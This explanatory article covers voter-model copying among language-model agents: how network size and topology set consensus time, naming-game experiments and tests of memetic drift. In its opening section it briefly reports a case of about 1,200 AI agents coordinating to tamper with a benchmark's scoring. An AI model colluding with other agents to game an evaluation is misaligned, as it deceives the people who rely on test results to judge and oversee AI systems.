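# Voter-style imitation among AI agents: how far network size predicts consensus, and whether fixed-policy agents keep a minority behaviour alive

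## What does it mean for AI agents to imitate like voters?

The voter model is a mathematical description of a population whose members copy one another. Each member holds one of two or more options, and every so often one member adopts the option of a randomly chosen neighbour. Researchers have used the model to study competing species, genes and political opinions, and they now use it as a baseline for populations of AI agents. These agents are programs that use a language model to read messages, choose actions and send output to one another.

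Large populations of interacting AI agents already exist. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) describes Moltbook, an agent-only social platform where hundreds of thousands of agents form communities. It also cites a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring. If agents in populations like these copy one another's choices, they may all end up doing the same thing without anyone planning it. Does the number of agents predict when they will all behave alike? Can a few agents that never change their behaviour keep a rarer behaviour going among the others?

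A behaviour is a choice from a list that other agents can observe, such as a word for an object or a file format. Two options are often enough. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), includes the decision to adopt a particular behaviour among the cases that a yes or no can represent. A network records which agents can influence which. Linked agents are neighbours, and in a fully connected network every agent is a neighbour of every other. A free agent can change its behaviour by imitation, while a fixed-policy agent influences others but never changes. Fixed-policy agents are also called zealots, stubborn agents or committed agents. Consensus means that every agent shows the same behaviour.

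### The voter rule, run by hand

In each step of the voter rule, a randomly chosen agent adopts the current behaviour of one of its neighbours, also chosen at random. In a population of N agents, N steps make a round, so each agent gets on average one opportunity per round to change.

Take four free coding agents, A to D, in a fully connected network. A and B indent their code with tabs, C and D with spaces. One possible run goes like this:

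| Step | What happens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | tabs | tabs | spaces | spaces |
| 1 | C copies A | tabs | tabs | tabs | spaces |
| 2 | B copies C, no change | tabs | tabs | tabs | spaces |
| 3 | A copies D | spaces | tabs | tabs | spaces |
| 4 | B copies D | spaces | spaces | tabs | spaces |
| 5 | C copies A | spaces | spaces | spaces | spaces |

Consensus came after five steps, or one and a quarter rounds, compared with an average of seven steps for four agents starting from an even split. Tabs led three to one after the first step and still lost, which is less surprising than it seems, because the next change was as likely to shrink that majority as to enlarge it. At three to one, the lone spaces agent is selected to update with probability 1/4 and must then copy tabs. A tabs agent is selected with probability 3/4 and copies the spaces agent with probability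 1/3, which also gives 1/4. In general, if k of N agents in a fully connected network use tabs, that number rises by one with probability k(N − k)/(N(N − 1)) and falls by one with the same probability. This movement, which depends only on who happens to copy whom, is called drift.

A majority's only advantage is that it has fewer agents left to convert. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) proves that in fully connected networks the expected share of a behaviour stays constant from step to step, so its probability of winning equals its starting share. If three out of four agents start with tabs, tabs have a 75% chance of winning.

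Once all four agents use spaces, none can return to tabs, because an agent can copy only what a neighbour currently shows. Probability theorists call a state that a process can enter but not leave an absorbing state. With two behaviours and only free agents on a connected network, the voter rule has two absorbing states, all tabs and all spaces, and random copying eventually brings the population to one of them. Whatever the current mixture of our four agents, the probability of consensus within the next two steps is at least 1/6, so the probability that a mixture survives 100 steps is below one in 9,000. Larger populations take longer, but the same argument holds for any finite number of agents. It fails if agents sometimes change without copying anyone, or if fixed-policy agents keep to different behaviours.

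It also matters that the agents update one at a time. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025), a survey that covers computer science as well as physics, defines the voter model with all agents updating at once, and notes that physicists mostly study the version with separate updates. Two linked agents with different behaviours reach consensus at the first copy if they update one at a time, but swap behaviours forever if they update together.

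Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury introduced the voter model in 1973 to describe two species competing for territory. In their version, a "copy" is one species invading a neighbouring site. Holley and Liggett gave the model its present name in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model* (1975), and studied its long-run behaviour in infinite populations.

### How one agent's output becomes another's choice

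Language-model agents imitate one another without anyone programming the voter rule into them, because a language model conditions its output on the text in its context. It adjusts to patterns in that text without any change to its trained weights, which researchers call in-context learning. When one agent's message enters another agent's context, it acts as evidence and shifts the probabilities of the second agent's next output. That output then enters a third agent's context. Tanaka calls this loop "mutual in-context learning". The agents learn from data that the population itself generates, so an arbitrary early choice can later serve as evidence for repeating it.

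What travels between agents is normally a definite choice, and this separates copying from averaging. In the averaging models that go back to the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974, each agent holds a number, such as a degree of support, and moves it towards the numbers of others. Tanaka writes both processes as one formula. Let x be a listener's probabilities for the available labels, y the message it receives, and α, between 0 and 1, the strength of its reaction. The new probabilities are

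x′ = (1 − α)x + αy.

The term y is the speaker's full set of probabilities under averaging, and a single label drawn from those probabilities under copying. Suppose two agents are each undecided between tabs and spaces, at 50% each, and α is 0.2. With averaging, the listener computes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 and stays at 50%, so a population in which every agent starts undecided never changes. With copying, the speaker must say either "tabs" or "spaces". If it says "tabs", the listener moves to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 60%, and is now more likely to pass "tabs" on.

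At α = 1, the listener's previous leaning disappears, and once every agent has listened at least once, the process is exactly the voter rule. For smaller α, agents keep some memory of earlier messages. Tanaka's simulations still tend to end with one winner in this case, but the proof of absorption covers only α = 1. If agents send several sampled answers instead of one, their behaviour falls between copying and averaging, because a longer list reflects the speaker's probabilities more accurately.

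### The naming game

Several experiments on conventions among language-model agents use the naming game, in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to choose the same word. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version, in which each agent keeps an inventory of words. A speaker says a random word from its inventory. If the listener already has that word, both agents discard all their others; if not, the listener adds it to its inventory. An agent therefore needs to encounter a word twice before discarding the others, whereas a voter switches after one encounter.

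In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced the inventory with a language model prompted with its own history. Their standard population had 24 agents choosing from ten single-letter names. At every interaction, the program drew two agents at random and gave each a prompt with the rules, the list of names in shuffled order, and a record of that agent's last five interactions: its own choice, the partner's choice, whether they matched, and the score. Both agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt did not mention a population, and points depended only on whether the pair matched.

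They also measured how a single exchange shifts the next choice, using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with two names, Q and M. With an empty memory, the model chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically an even split. After one interaction, it chose its partner's last word at least 95% of the time, whichever word that was and whether or not the two had matched. This is very close to the copying step of the voter rule. With two interactions in memory, the model copied less consistently. In seven of the eight most likely histories, it still chose its partner's latest word at least 84% of the time, but after playing Q against M and then M against Q, it chose its partner's latest word, Q, only 45% of the time.

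Even if agents copied their partners perfectly, this protocol would not follow the voter rule, because both agents in a pair update. A mismatched pair would swap words, like the two simultaneous voters above, so the number of agents using each word would never change. (Clifford and Sudbury had already contrasted invasion with a process in which neighbours exchange territories.) Agreement in the two-sided game must therefore come from departures from plain copying, such as the longer memory. Tanaka's experiments are closer to the voter rule because the program picks a speaker and a listener, and only the listener's memory changes.

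*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that payoffs for matching are already known to produce conventions, so the result of Ashery and colleagues cannot show where the norms of language models come from. The objection has some force for imitation, since an agent rewarded for matching has a reason to repeat its partner's word. But rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because Tanaka's agents received none and had no correct answer to find, yet they still converged.

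De Nobili and colleagues measured the distance from voter-like behaviour in another way. They kept the classical inventories but let a language model decide whether the listener accepts the proposed word. If the listener accepts, both agents drop all their other words. They call the case where the listener accepts every word, familiar or not, the "voter-like" limit. The three small models they tested fell well short of this limit. Phi-3 14B almost never accepted an unfamiliar word. Mistral 7B did so in at most about 15% of cases early in a run and later not at all. Llama 3.1 8B reached about 50%, but only early on and at the highest setting of temperature, the parameter that controls how random a model's output is.

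### Live models and extracted policies

One of two ways to run these populations is to query a language model each time an agent has to choose, as Ashery and colleagues did. With three of the four models they tested, the agents settled on a shared name by round 15, which for 24 agents means 360 interactions and 720 calls to the model. With 100,000 agents, a single round would take 200,000 calls.

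Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extract the model's choice probabilities once and then simulate agents without running the model again. With two words, each remembered interaction can take four forms, depending on the agent's own word and its partner's. An agent that remembers up to five interactions can therefore be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 memory states. For each state, they write the corresponding prompt, read the model's scores for the two allowed words at the start of its answer, and convert the scores into probabilities. A simulated agent looks up its current state in this table and draws a word. Passaro and colleagues reuse the same tables for populations of up to 100,000.

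The shortcut was accurate in the cases Flint and colleagues tested. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and the words "his" and "her", they compared the extracted probabilities with 1,000 live answers in each of 64 memory states. Four states differed at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about three. In three combinations of model and word pair, live populations also settled on each convention about as often as simulated ones did. The tables come from one prompt, one memory length and a format in which the model answers before giving its reasons, so they describe agents that do not reason in writing before they choose.

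When language models do the copying, a population that reaches consensus may not stay there. In Flint and colleagues' equations, consensus is absorbing, meaning the population never leaves it, provided that an agent whose memory holds only one word produces that word with probability exactly 1. Real models can fall slightly short of that. In Ashery and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.1, an agent whose memory held only two successful matches on Q still chose M 1.1% of the time, and populations of that model that started from consensus on the weaker of two names abandoned it without any fixed-policy agents.

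For this reason, and because random lapses occur, most experiments count a population as agreed once it passes a threshold:

| Study | How the agents run | Population | Words | What counts as consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | live | mostly 24, up to 200 | 2 to 26 | 95% of the last 3N interactions match (when testing whether a convention flips) |
| Flint and colleagues | extracted | 2 to at least about 10,000 | 2 | 98% of the last 3N interactions match |
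| Passaro and colleagues | extracted | 1,000 to 100,000 | 2 | running match rate above 98% |
| Tanaka | live | 2 to 32, and up to 800 in one test | 2, 3 or 10 | squared shares of the labels sum to 0.9, roughly a 95% share for one label |
| De Nobili and colleagues | live | 50 to 150 | 10,000 | one word left in all inventories |

Comparing times across studies requires the same care. A round of N interactions changes N memories if only the listener updates, as in Tanaka's protocol and the voter rule, but 2N if both partners update. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a live naming game on networks of 16 agents, a "round" is a single interaction, so 16 of its rounds equal one round as defined here.

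## How long does pure copying take to reach consensus?

If 1,000 free agents in a fully connected network start evenly split between tabs and spaces, the voter rule takes about 693 rounds on average to reach consensus. If only one of the 1,000 starts with tabs, the average is about 8 rounds. Both numbers come from a formula that Sood, Antal and Redner (2007) derive in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* as a baseline before turning to networks where some agents have far more neighbours than others.

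### The chance of winning and the mean time

Under the voter rule, the expected share of agents that use tabs stays constant. At consensus, the share is 1 if tabs have won and 0 if they have lost. If tabs win with probability P, the expected final share is therefore P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P, so P must equal the starting share. Redner (2017), in *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks*, points out that this result needs no further calculation. It does not depend on population size, so a behaviour that starts with 30% of the agents has a 30% chance of winning whether there are ten agents or ten million.

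The mean time follows from looking one step ahead. Write T(x) for the mean number of rounds still to go when the share is x. One step uses up 1/N of a round, and after it the share has gone up, gone down or stayed put. In a large population, the probabilities of going up and of going down are both close to x(1 − x), so

T(x) = 1/N + x(1 − x)T(x + 1/N) + x(1 − x)T(x − 1/N) + [1 − 2x(1 − x)]T(x).

Collecting the terms gives

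x(1 − x)[T(x + 1/N) − 2T(x) + T(x − 1/N)] = −1/N.

For large N, the expression in square brackets is close to the second derivative of T divided by N². The equation then becomes

T″(x) = −N/[x(1 − x)].

No time remains once consensus has arrived, so T(0) = T(1) = 0. Integrating twice under these conditions gives

T(x) = −N[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. At x = 1/2 this is N ln 2, or 0.693N. The approximation is good for large populations and poor for tiny ones. For N = 1,000, an exact sum over all the possible splits gives 692 rounds from an even start and 7.5 from a single dissenter, while the formula gives 693 and 7.9. For the four coding agents, the formula gives 2.8 rounds and the true mean is 1.75.

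The factor N comes from the length of a random walk. The number of agents using tabs starts at 500 and changes by one at a time until it reaches 0 or 1,000, which takes an unbiased walk 500 × 500 = 250,000 moves on average. Most steps change nothing because the two agents already agree, so the 250,000 moves take about 693,000 steps. Doubling the number of agents quadruples the number of moves, but it also doubles the number of steps in a round, so the time in rounds only doubles.

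Sood and colleagues also work out the mean time separately for runs that a behaviour wins and runs that it loses. For 1,000 fully connected agents, their formulas give:

| Starting share of tabs | Chance that tabs win | Mean rounds to consensus | Mean if tabs win | Mean if tabs lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 693 | 693 | 693 |
| 25% | 25% | 562 | 863 | 462 |
| 10% | 10% | 325 | 948 | 256 |
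| 1% | 1% | 56 | 995 | 47 |
| 0.1% (one agent) | 0.1% | 8 | 1,000 | 7 |

The average of 8 rounds to consensus for a lone dissenter covers two outcomes. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the dissenting behaviour vanishes, typically within a few rounds. In the remaining run, it spreads to the whole population, which takes about 1,000 rounds.

### Following each behaviour back to its source

A second derivation traces the copying backwards and works for any network. In the run of the four coding agents, C copied A, then B copied C, A copied D, B copied D and finally C copied A. We put a marker on each agent at the end of the run and go through the steps in reverse order. At each step, any markers on the agent that copied move to the agent it copied from.

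Undoing step 5 moves C's marker to A, where it joins A's own. Undoing step 4 moves B's marker to D. Undoing step 3 moves both markers on A to D, so all four are now on D. Steps 2 and 1 changed only B and C, which no longer carry markers. Every agent's final behaviour therefore comes from D's starting behaviour, spaces. The same five copies would have produced consensus even if the four agents had started with four different behaviours.

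Mathematicians call the markers coalescing random walks, because each one moves to randomly chosen neighbours and two that meet continue as one. *Meeting, coalescence and consensus time on random directed graphs* (2023) explains that reading a record of who copied whom forwards gives the voter rule, and reading the same record backwards gives the walks. Consensus is certain once the walks have merged into one, but it can come sooner, because the remaining ancestors may all have started with the same behaviour.

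In a fully connected network with k markers remaining, the updating agent carries a marker with probability k/N, and the agent it copies carries another with probability (k − 1)/(N − 1). The mean wait for the next merger is therefore (N − 1)/[k(k − 1)] rounds. With 1,000 agents, it takes about 499 rounds for 1,000 markers to merge into two, and another 500 for the last two to merge. *Interacting particle systems as stochastic social dynamics* (2013) does the same calculation and gets a total of 2N instead of N, but only because its agents update half as often per unit of time.

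Consensus takes about 998 rounds on average when every agent starts with a different behaviour. It takes about 948 rounds when ten behaviours start with equal shares and 693 when two do, so extra behaviours add relatively little time.

The mean time to consensus also depends on the update schedule. If agents update one at a time, the last two markers make about two moves per round between them, and each move has about a 1/N chance of landing on the other marker. If all agents update at once, as in the definition Shirzadi and colleagues use, both markers jump together and have about a 1/N chance per round of landing on the same agent. The mean time from an even split is then twice as long, about 1,386 rounds for 1,000 agents.

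### Rings, grids and sparse networks

When agents can copy only their neighbours, the markers move from neighbour to neighbour until they meet. On a ring of 1,000 agents, two markers that start on opposite sides take 125,000 rounds on average to meet, compared with about 500 in a fully connected network. Mean consensus time grows as N² on a ring, as N log N on a square grid, and as N on a cubic lattice or any higher-dimensional lattice. Going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 therefore multiplies the time by 100 on a ring, by about 13 on a square grid and by 10 on a cubic lattice.

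The break between two and three dimensions comes from a classical fact about random walks. On an infinite line or plane, a walker is certain to return to its starting point eventually, and two walkers are certain to meet. In three or more dimensions, they may never meet. Capannoli and den Hollander (2024), in *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs*, explain that in infinite populations in one and two dimensions, the only lasting states are the two consensus states and random choices between them. In three or more dimensions, the two behaviours can coexist in a lasting state at any share between 0 and 1. A finite population still reaches consensus, but on a cubic lattice, two markers that don't meet early soon spread over the whole network, and their meeting time then depends mainly on the number of agents.

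Random networks resemble the cubic lattice in this respect, even if each agent has only a few neighbours. *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (Avena, Capannoli and colleagues, 2025) cites an exact result that when every agent has d random neighbours, consensus takes (d − 1)/(d − 2) times as long as in a fully connected population. Starting from an even split, 1,000 agents need about 1,040 rounds with four neighbours each and about 780 with ten. Consensus takes longer because neighbours have often copied each other already, so more steps change nothing.

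*On the coalescence time of reversible random walks* (2010) proves that, on any network with two-way links, the mean consensus time is at most a fixed multiple of the network's hitting time. The hitting time is the mean time a single random walker needs to reach a given agent from the worst starting point.

### A few agents with many neighbours

An agent's degree is its number of neighbours. Suppose a population of 10,000 has 9,900 agents of degree 4 and 100 hubs of degree 100. Every agent copies once per round on average, whatever its degree, but 100 others can copy each hub. If links are otherwise random, other agents copy each hub about 20 times per round and each low-degree agent about 0.8 times.

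In such a network, a behaviour's plain share of agents no longer stays constant on average, and it no longer gives the chance of winning. Sood and colleagues show that weighting each agent by its degree makes the share constant on average again. Take a link between a hub of degree 100 and an agent of degree 4. When the hub updates, it copies the other agent with probability 1/100, and when the other agent updates, it copies the hub with probability 1/4. Multiplying each probability by the degree of the agent that changes gives 1 in both cases, so the expected changes cancel. A behaviour's chance of winning is therefore its share of all link ends. The 100 hubs make up 1% of the agents but hold 10,000 of the 49,600 link ends. If they all start with tabs and everyone else starts with spaces, tabs win about 20% of the time.

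Hubs also make consensus faster, and the markers show by how much. A marker that has wandered for a while sits on a given agent with a probability proportional to that agent's degree. Two markers are therefore more likely to find themselves on the same agent than they would be if all degrees were equal. That probability is 1/N with equal degrees, and in general it is 1/N_eff, where

N_eff = N × (mean degree)² / (mean squared degree).

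Sood and colleagues call N_eff the effective population size. The mean consensus time is given by the formula for T(x), with N_eff in place of N and the degree-weighted share in place of x. In the example, the mean degree is 4.96 and the mean squared degree is 115.84, so N_eff is 10,000 × 4.96²/115.84, or about 2,120. From an even split, these 10,000 agents need about 1,470 rounds to reach consensus, compared with 6,930 for a fully connected population of the same size.

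Consensus time grows more slowly than N when agents' degrees vary widely enough. In many networks, the number of agents with degree k falls off roughly as k to the power −ν. Consensus time still grows as N when ν is above 3, but at ν = 2.5 it grows only as N to the power 2/3, so ten times as many agents take less than five times as long. Sood and colleagues saw consensus after 1,742 rounds in one simulated run with 200,000 agents, ν = 2.5 and a mean degree of 8.

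The formula assumes that the degrees of neighbouring agents are unrelated, though the result seems fairly robust to this. In simulated networks that violate the assumption, consensus times were within 15% of those in networks that satisfy it. A more serious limitation is that the formula leaves out the delay in sparse networks. When every agent has four neighbours, it gives N_eff = N, but the exact consensus time is 1.5 times as long as that implies. Avena and colleagues note that nobody has found the exact multiplier for networks with two-way links and unequal degrees, so the figure of 2,120 is a rough estimate.

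### Pushing instead of copying

In the reverse of the voter rule, which Sood and colleagues call the invasion process, a randomly chosen agent passes its behaviour to a random neighbour. Clifford and Sudbury's competing species spread this way. A third version, link updating, picks a random link, and then one of the two agents it connects, also chosen at random, copies the other.

On networks where all agents have the same degree, the three versions coincide, as *Heterogeneous pair approximation for voter models on networks* (2009) notes. With hubs they differ greatly, because pushing turns the hub's position from an advantage into a weakness. Each of a hub's 100 neighbours can now overwrite it, and together they do so about 20 times per round. The quantity that stays constant on average is the share weighted by one over the degree, and N_eff becomes N × (mean degree) × (mean of one over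 the degree). For the population with 100 hubs, the three versions compare as follows:

| Update | N_eff | Mean rounds from an even split | Chance that a behaviour held by all the hubs, and only by them, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from a neighbour | 2,120 | 1,470 | 20% |
| Random link | 10,000 | 6,930 | 1% |
| Push to a neighbour | 12,300 | 8,510 | 0.04% |

The extreme case is a star, in which a single hub is the only neighbour of every other agent. If the hub disagrees with all the others, its behaviour takes over half the time when agents copy their neighbours, but with a probability of only roughly 1/N² when they push their own behaviour onto neighbours, where N is the number of outer agents. With 1,000 outer agents, that is about one in a million.

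*Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), a review of the field, reports that consensus time grows in proportion to N under link updating, whatever the nodes' degrees, and under pushing in all power-law networks with an exponent above 2. Only copying gives slower growth in networks with hubs. An AI agent copies when it polls a peer before acting and pushes when its unrequested message overwrites a peer's choice, so the formula that applies to a population of agents depends on how they interact as well as on their network.

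### One-way links

If A reads B's output but B never reads A's, the link has a direction. Each agent then has two degrees, the number of agents it can copy and the number of agents that can copy it. The second degree sets the scale of the consensus time. Avena and colleagues give the mean consensus time as ϑN times the same logarithmic factor as before, −[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]. The multiplier ϑ is of the order of the squared mean of the second degree divided by its mean square, as with two-way links. The first degree affects only the exact value of ϑ.

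Their formula for ϑ is explicit, so directed networks are better understood here than undirected ones. If every agent copies from four others and is copied by four others, ϑ is about 1.15, which means a 15% delay, compared with 50% when each agent has four two-way links. The 2023 paper on random directed graphs proved the formula for networks whose degrees stay below a fixed limit. For networks with very large hubs, the formula is a conjecture, which Avena and colleagues support with simulations of up to 3,000 agents.

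All of this assumes that any agent can influence any other, directly or through intermediaries. An agent that copies nobody is in effect a fixed-policy agent.

### Separate groups

Dividing a population into tight groups need not delay consensus if the groups have enough links between them. In *Voter model on the two-clique graph*, Masuda (2014) simulated two groups of equal size, each fully connected internally, and found that about one cross-link per agent was enough to make them behave like a single population. The simulations used link updating and groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Two groups of 500 with some 500 links between them thus need the same 693 rounds as a single population of 1,000.

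With fewer links between the two groups, the time to consensus grows in inverse proportion to the number of links. With a single link, it is of the order of the group size squared, here 250,000 rounds. Each group first reaches agreement internally, and half the time the two groups settle on different behaviours. When a behaviour then crosses the link, only one of the 500 agents in the other group holds it, and it has a 1/500 chance of taking over, so it takes hundreds of crossings before one succeeds. Consensus is this slow even though no two agents in Masuda's network are more than three links apart.

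Yerlanov, Kilpatrick and Rodríguez (2026), in *Modularity, asymmetry, and polarization shape consensus speed in the voter model*, explain why moderate separation matters so little. In their model, when two agents with different behaviours meet, each independently adopts the other's with probability p. The share of agents with each behaviour first becomes equal across the two groups, within a few rounds unless contact between the groups is rare. The whole population then drifts to consensus at a speed that does not depend on the proportion of contact between groups. For groups of equal size with the same initial shares, separation only adds delay. If the groups differ in size and start with opposite majorities, an intermediate amount of contact can bring consensus fastest.

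The same paper reports that an asymmetric population of 1,000 took about 30% longer to reach consensus than a symmetric one. This is weak evidence that asymmetry itself slows consensus, because p also changed from 1/2 to 3/4 between the two cases. According to the paper's analysis, the length of the slow stage is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], so the change in p alone would lengthen that stage by a third.

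### How far one run can stray from the average

When 1,000 fully connected agents start evenly split, they take a mean of 693 rounds to reach consensus, but individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 509 rounds. Half of all runs finish within about 550 rounds, and nine in ten take between about 180 and 1,700. About 9% last more than twice the mean.

Larger populations do not make the timing more predictable. The standard deviation stays at about 73% of the mean however many agents there are, because much of the time is spent waiting for the last two markers to meet. This is a single memoryless event, so its randomness does not average out. Du, Ha and Solé-Pi (2025) encountered this variability in *Sharp threshold for network recovery from voter model dynamics*, when they studied how well an observer could reconstruct a random directed network by watching its agents copy.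 The observer learns nothing more after consensus, and because consensus times vary by an amount of order N, a single run may end too early to reveal the network.

Many other networks share this distribution once time is measured relative to their own mean consensus time. *Mean field conditions for coalescing random walks* (2011) proves this for networks, including directed ones, in which walkers spread out quickly and don't mostly gather at a few agents. Avena and colleagues compared the predicted distribution with simulations on directed networks of 1,000 agents. The prediction matched closely as long as the mean degree stayed finite in the limit of large networks, but differed noticeably from the simulations when a few enormous hubs dominated. Consensus time also varies between networks with unequal degrees. Among random networks built from the same list of degrees, those with a larger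 top hub tended to reach consensus sooner.

Testing the formula therefore takes many runs. At N = 1,000, the average consensus time over 100 runs still has a standard error of about 51 rounds, or 7% of the mean.

The winner is even harder to predict, because full knowledge of the network gives only a probability. Each behaviour's chance of winning equals its starting share of agents, weighted by degree where degrees differ, and the outcome does not become more certain as N grows. These chances change during a run, but slowly. When 80% of 1,000 fully connected agents use tabs, spaces still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and consensus takes another 500 rounds on average, only 193 fewer than from an even split.

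## Do language-model agents without a preference follow the same law?

In populations of 2 to 32 language-model agents with no reason to prefer any label, consensus time grows with population size much as it does under the voter rule. Tanaka found that the number of steps to consensus grows nearly as the square of the population size N, so the number of rounds grows nearly in proportion to N.

The model behind this test has a forerunner that describes human speakers. In *Utterance Selection Model of Language Change*, Baxter, Blythe and colleagues gave each speaker a stored frequency for every variant of an expression, such as two pronunciations of a vowel. When two speakers meet, each utters a random sample from these frequencies, and both then shift their frequencies slightly towards what they said and heard. Even if nobody favours a variant, all but one eventually disappear. *Language change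 in a multiple group society* (2013) reports that the time this takes is proportional to N².

### How sampled messages break an even split

In Tanaka's version, each of the N agents holds K probabilities, one per label, that add up to 1. Each step has three parts:

1. The program picks a speaker and a listener at random from the whole population.
2. The speaker draws m labels from its probabilities, with repeats allowed. The message y is the share of each label among the m draws.
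3. The listener moves a fraction α of the way towards the message, x′ = (1 − α)x + αy. The speaker does not change.

If 24 agents each give the labels A, B and C a probability of 1/3, exchanging full probabilities would change nothing, as in the example with tabs and spaces, because all agents hold the same ones. But a single sampled label breaks the even split. With α = 0.2 and m = 1, if the speaker names A, the listener's probability for A rises from 33.3% to 46.7%, and the population's average for A rises to 33.9%.

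Longer messages weaken this effect. With m = 3, the speaker names each label once in 22% of cases, which leaves the listener unchanged, and repeats a single label three times in only 11%.

Tanaka measures progress towards consensus by U, the sum of the squared average probabilities. U is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the population's average probabilities match. It is 1/3 in the example and 1 at consensus, and 1 − U measures the remaining disagreement. The first message raises U by

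(α²/N²)(1 − 1/K) = (0.04/576) × 2/3 ≈ 0.00005,

whichever label the speaker names. Later messages can push the population back towards an even split, but on average U never falls. Its expected change in a step is α²/N² times the expected squared distance between the message and the listener's probabilities, and a squared distance cannot be negative.

Agents can therefore agree without preferring any label or reasoning about which is best. Chance affects both who meets whom and which label the speaker draws, and Tanaka calls the result "memetic drift". With a neutral start, all three labels are equally likely to win. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which proposes building systems from many small language models, argues that groups governed by drift can reach confident conclusions that are only noise.

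### The predicted time

The distance between a message and its listener has two sources. The message differs by chance from the speaker's own probabilities, and the speaker's probabilities differ from the listener's. Tanaka's timing law keeps only the first source, on the assumption that agents stay similar to one another. Each step then removes a fraction α²/(mN²) of the disagreement, and after t steps

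1 − U(t) ≈ (1 − 1/K) exp[−α²t/(mN²)].

Disagreement falls to about 37% of its starting value over a time scale of mN²/α² steps, or mN/α² rounds. The square arises because the population average follows a random walk, as it does under the voter rule. One message shifts the average by roughly α/N in a random direction, so going from an even split to consensus takes about (N/α)² such shifts.

For 24 agents with α = 0.2 and m = 1, the time scale is 576/0.04 = 14,400 steps, or 600 rounds. For 240 agents, it is 1.44 million steps, or 6,000 rounds. With three labels, U reaches the experiments' threshold of 0.9 after 1.9 times the time scale, which is about 1,140 rounds for 24 agents and 11,400 for 240.

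We can check the constant exactly for pure copying, where α = 1 and m = 1. Every agent that has listened is then certain of one label, so its messages match its probabilities perfectly. The sampling noise that the approximation keeps is therefore zero, and all further change comes from differences between agents, which the approximation leaves out. We can get the actual rate from the backward-moving markers. Two markers merge with probability 2/[N(N − 1)] per step, so expected disagreement shrinks by the same fraction, about 2/N². The approximation gives 1/N², so its times are too long by a factor of two, although they grow correctly with N. Baxter, Blythe and McKane (2008), in *Fixation and consensus times on a network*, show that the merger rate of the last two lineages sets the consensus time in a wide class of copying models.

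Tanaka's appendix contains exact equations for both sources of change. Solving them together for large N gives a corrected time scale of

N²[2m(1 − α) + α]/(2α²) steps.

This is close to mN²/α² when α is small and equals N²/2 when α is 1. For m = 1, the two versions compare as follows:

| Agents | α | Time scale in rounds, Tanaka's approximation | Time scale in rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
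| 24 | 0.2 | 600 | 540 |
| 240 | 0.2 | 6,000 | 5,400 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 12 |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 120 |

The approximation is thus only about 10% off for agents that react weakly to each message. (Tanaka attributes a slight lag in simulations at α = 0.2 to differences between agents, but by these equations such differences raise U on average.)

### Tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

The experiments used made-up five-letter labels, such as "vokhg", to give the models no reason to favour one, because even a weak preference can decide which label wins in a large enough population. Each prompt identified an object only by a code, listed the three allowed labels in shuffled order, and showed the last ten labels the agent had received from others. The listener answered before the speaker's label entered its memory, so it could not repeat what the speaker had just said.

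Once per round, the program also asked every agent for a label without storing the answer, and estimated U from the replies. Consensus time was when U first reached 0.9 in one of these checks. Reaching 0.9 requires identical replies from all agents in populations of 16 or fewer, but allows one dissenter in populations of 24 and 32.

Tanaka ran populations of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 agents for 30 rounds each, with five runs per size for each of the two models. The results agreed with the predicted growth in three ways:

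- A single value of α per model, shared by all population sizes, fitted the average rise of U well.
- The early increase of U per step fell close to 1/N².
- Consensus time in steps grew close to N².

With 24 GPT-4o agents, each of the three labels won at least one run, as one would expect if chance picks the winner.

In a separate experiment on message length, four GPT-4o agents chose among ten labels for 30 rounds, with one to four labels per message and ten runs for each length. The early increase in U was proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of labels per message, so the population moved away from an even split about a quarter as fast with four labels as with one.

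This confirms the effect of message length on the start of a run, but not on consensus time. By the corrected formula, messages of four labels lengthen the time scale by a factor of 3.7 at α = 0.2, but do not change it at α = 1. A listener that fully adopts the speaker's message also adopts its mixture of labels, but further copying reduces that mixture to one label long before a large population agrees.

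Two later works study settings other than the bare naming task. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a revised version of Tanaka's paper, adds a test in which agents choose between municipal budget plans with neutral codes. In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Price and colleagues (2026) report that agents introduced their own labels for objects with no distinguishing features, and that independent populations settled on different labels. Drift predicts this variation, but any process that amplifies early chance differences would also produce it.

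### Is it really drift?

How fast a change happens is a harder test of drift than which variant wins. *Neutral evolution* (Blythe, 2011) reviews an attempt to explain New Zealand English by random copying among nineteenth-century settlers. The surviving variants were compatible with drift, even though two of them had started in the minority. But the dialect formed within about 50 years among some 100,000 or more speakers, which is far too fast for drift under any reasonable assumption about memory.

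Tanaka's experiments are weaker evidence about the absolute speed of convergence than about how convergence time grows with N, because α is fitted to the same curves that the model is meant to explain. An independent estimate of α would have to come from single exchanges, by measuring how far one message shifts an agent's next answer. Without that estimate, the model can fit a population that converges faster than expected by raising α.

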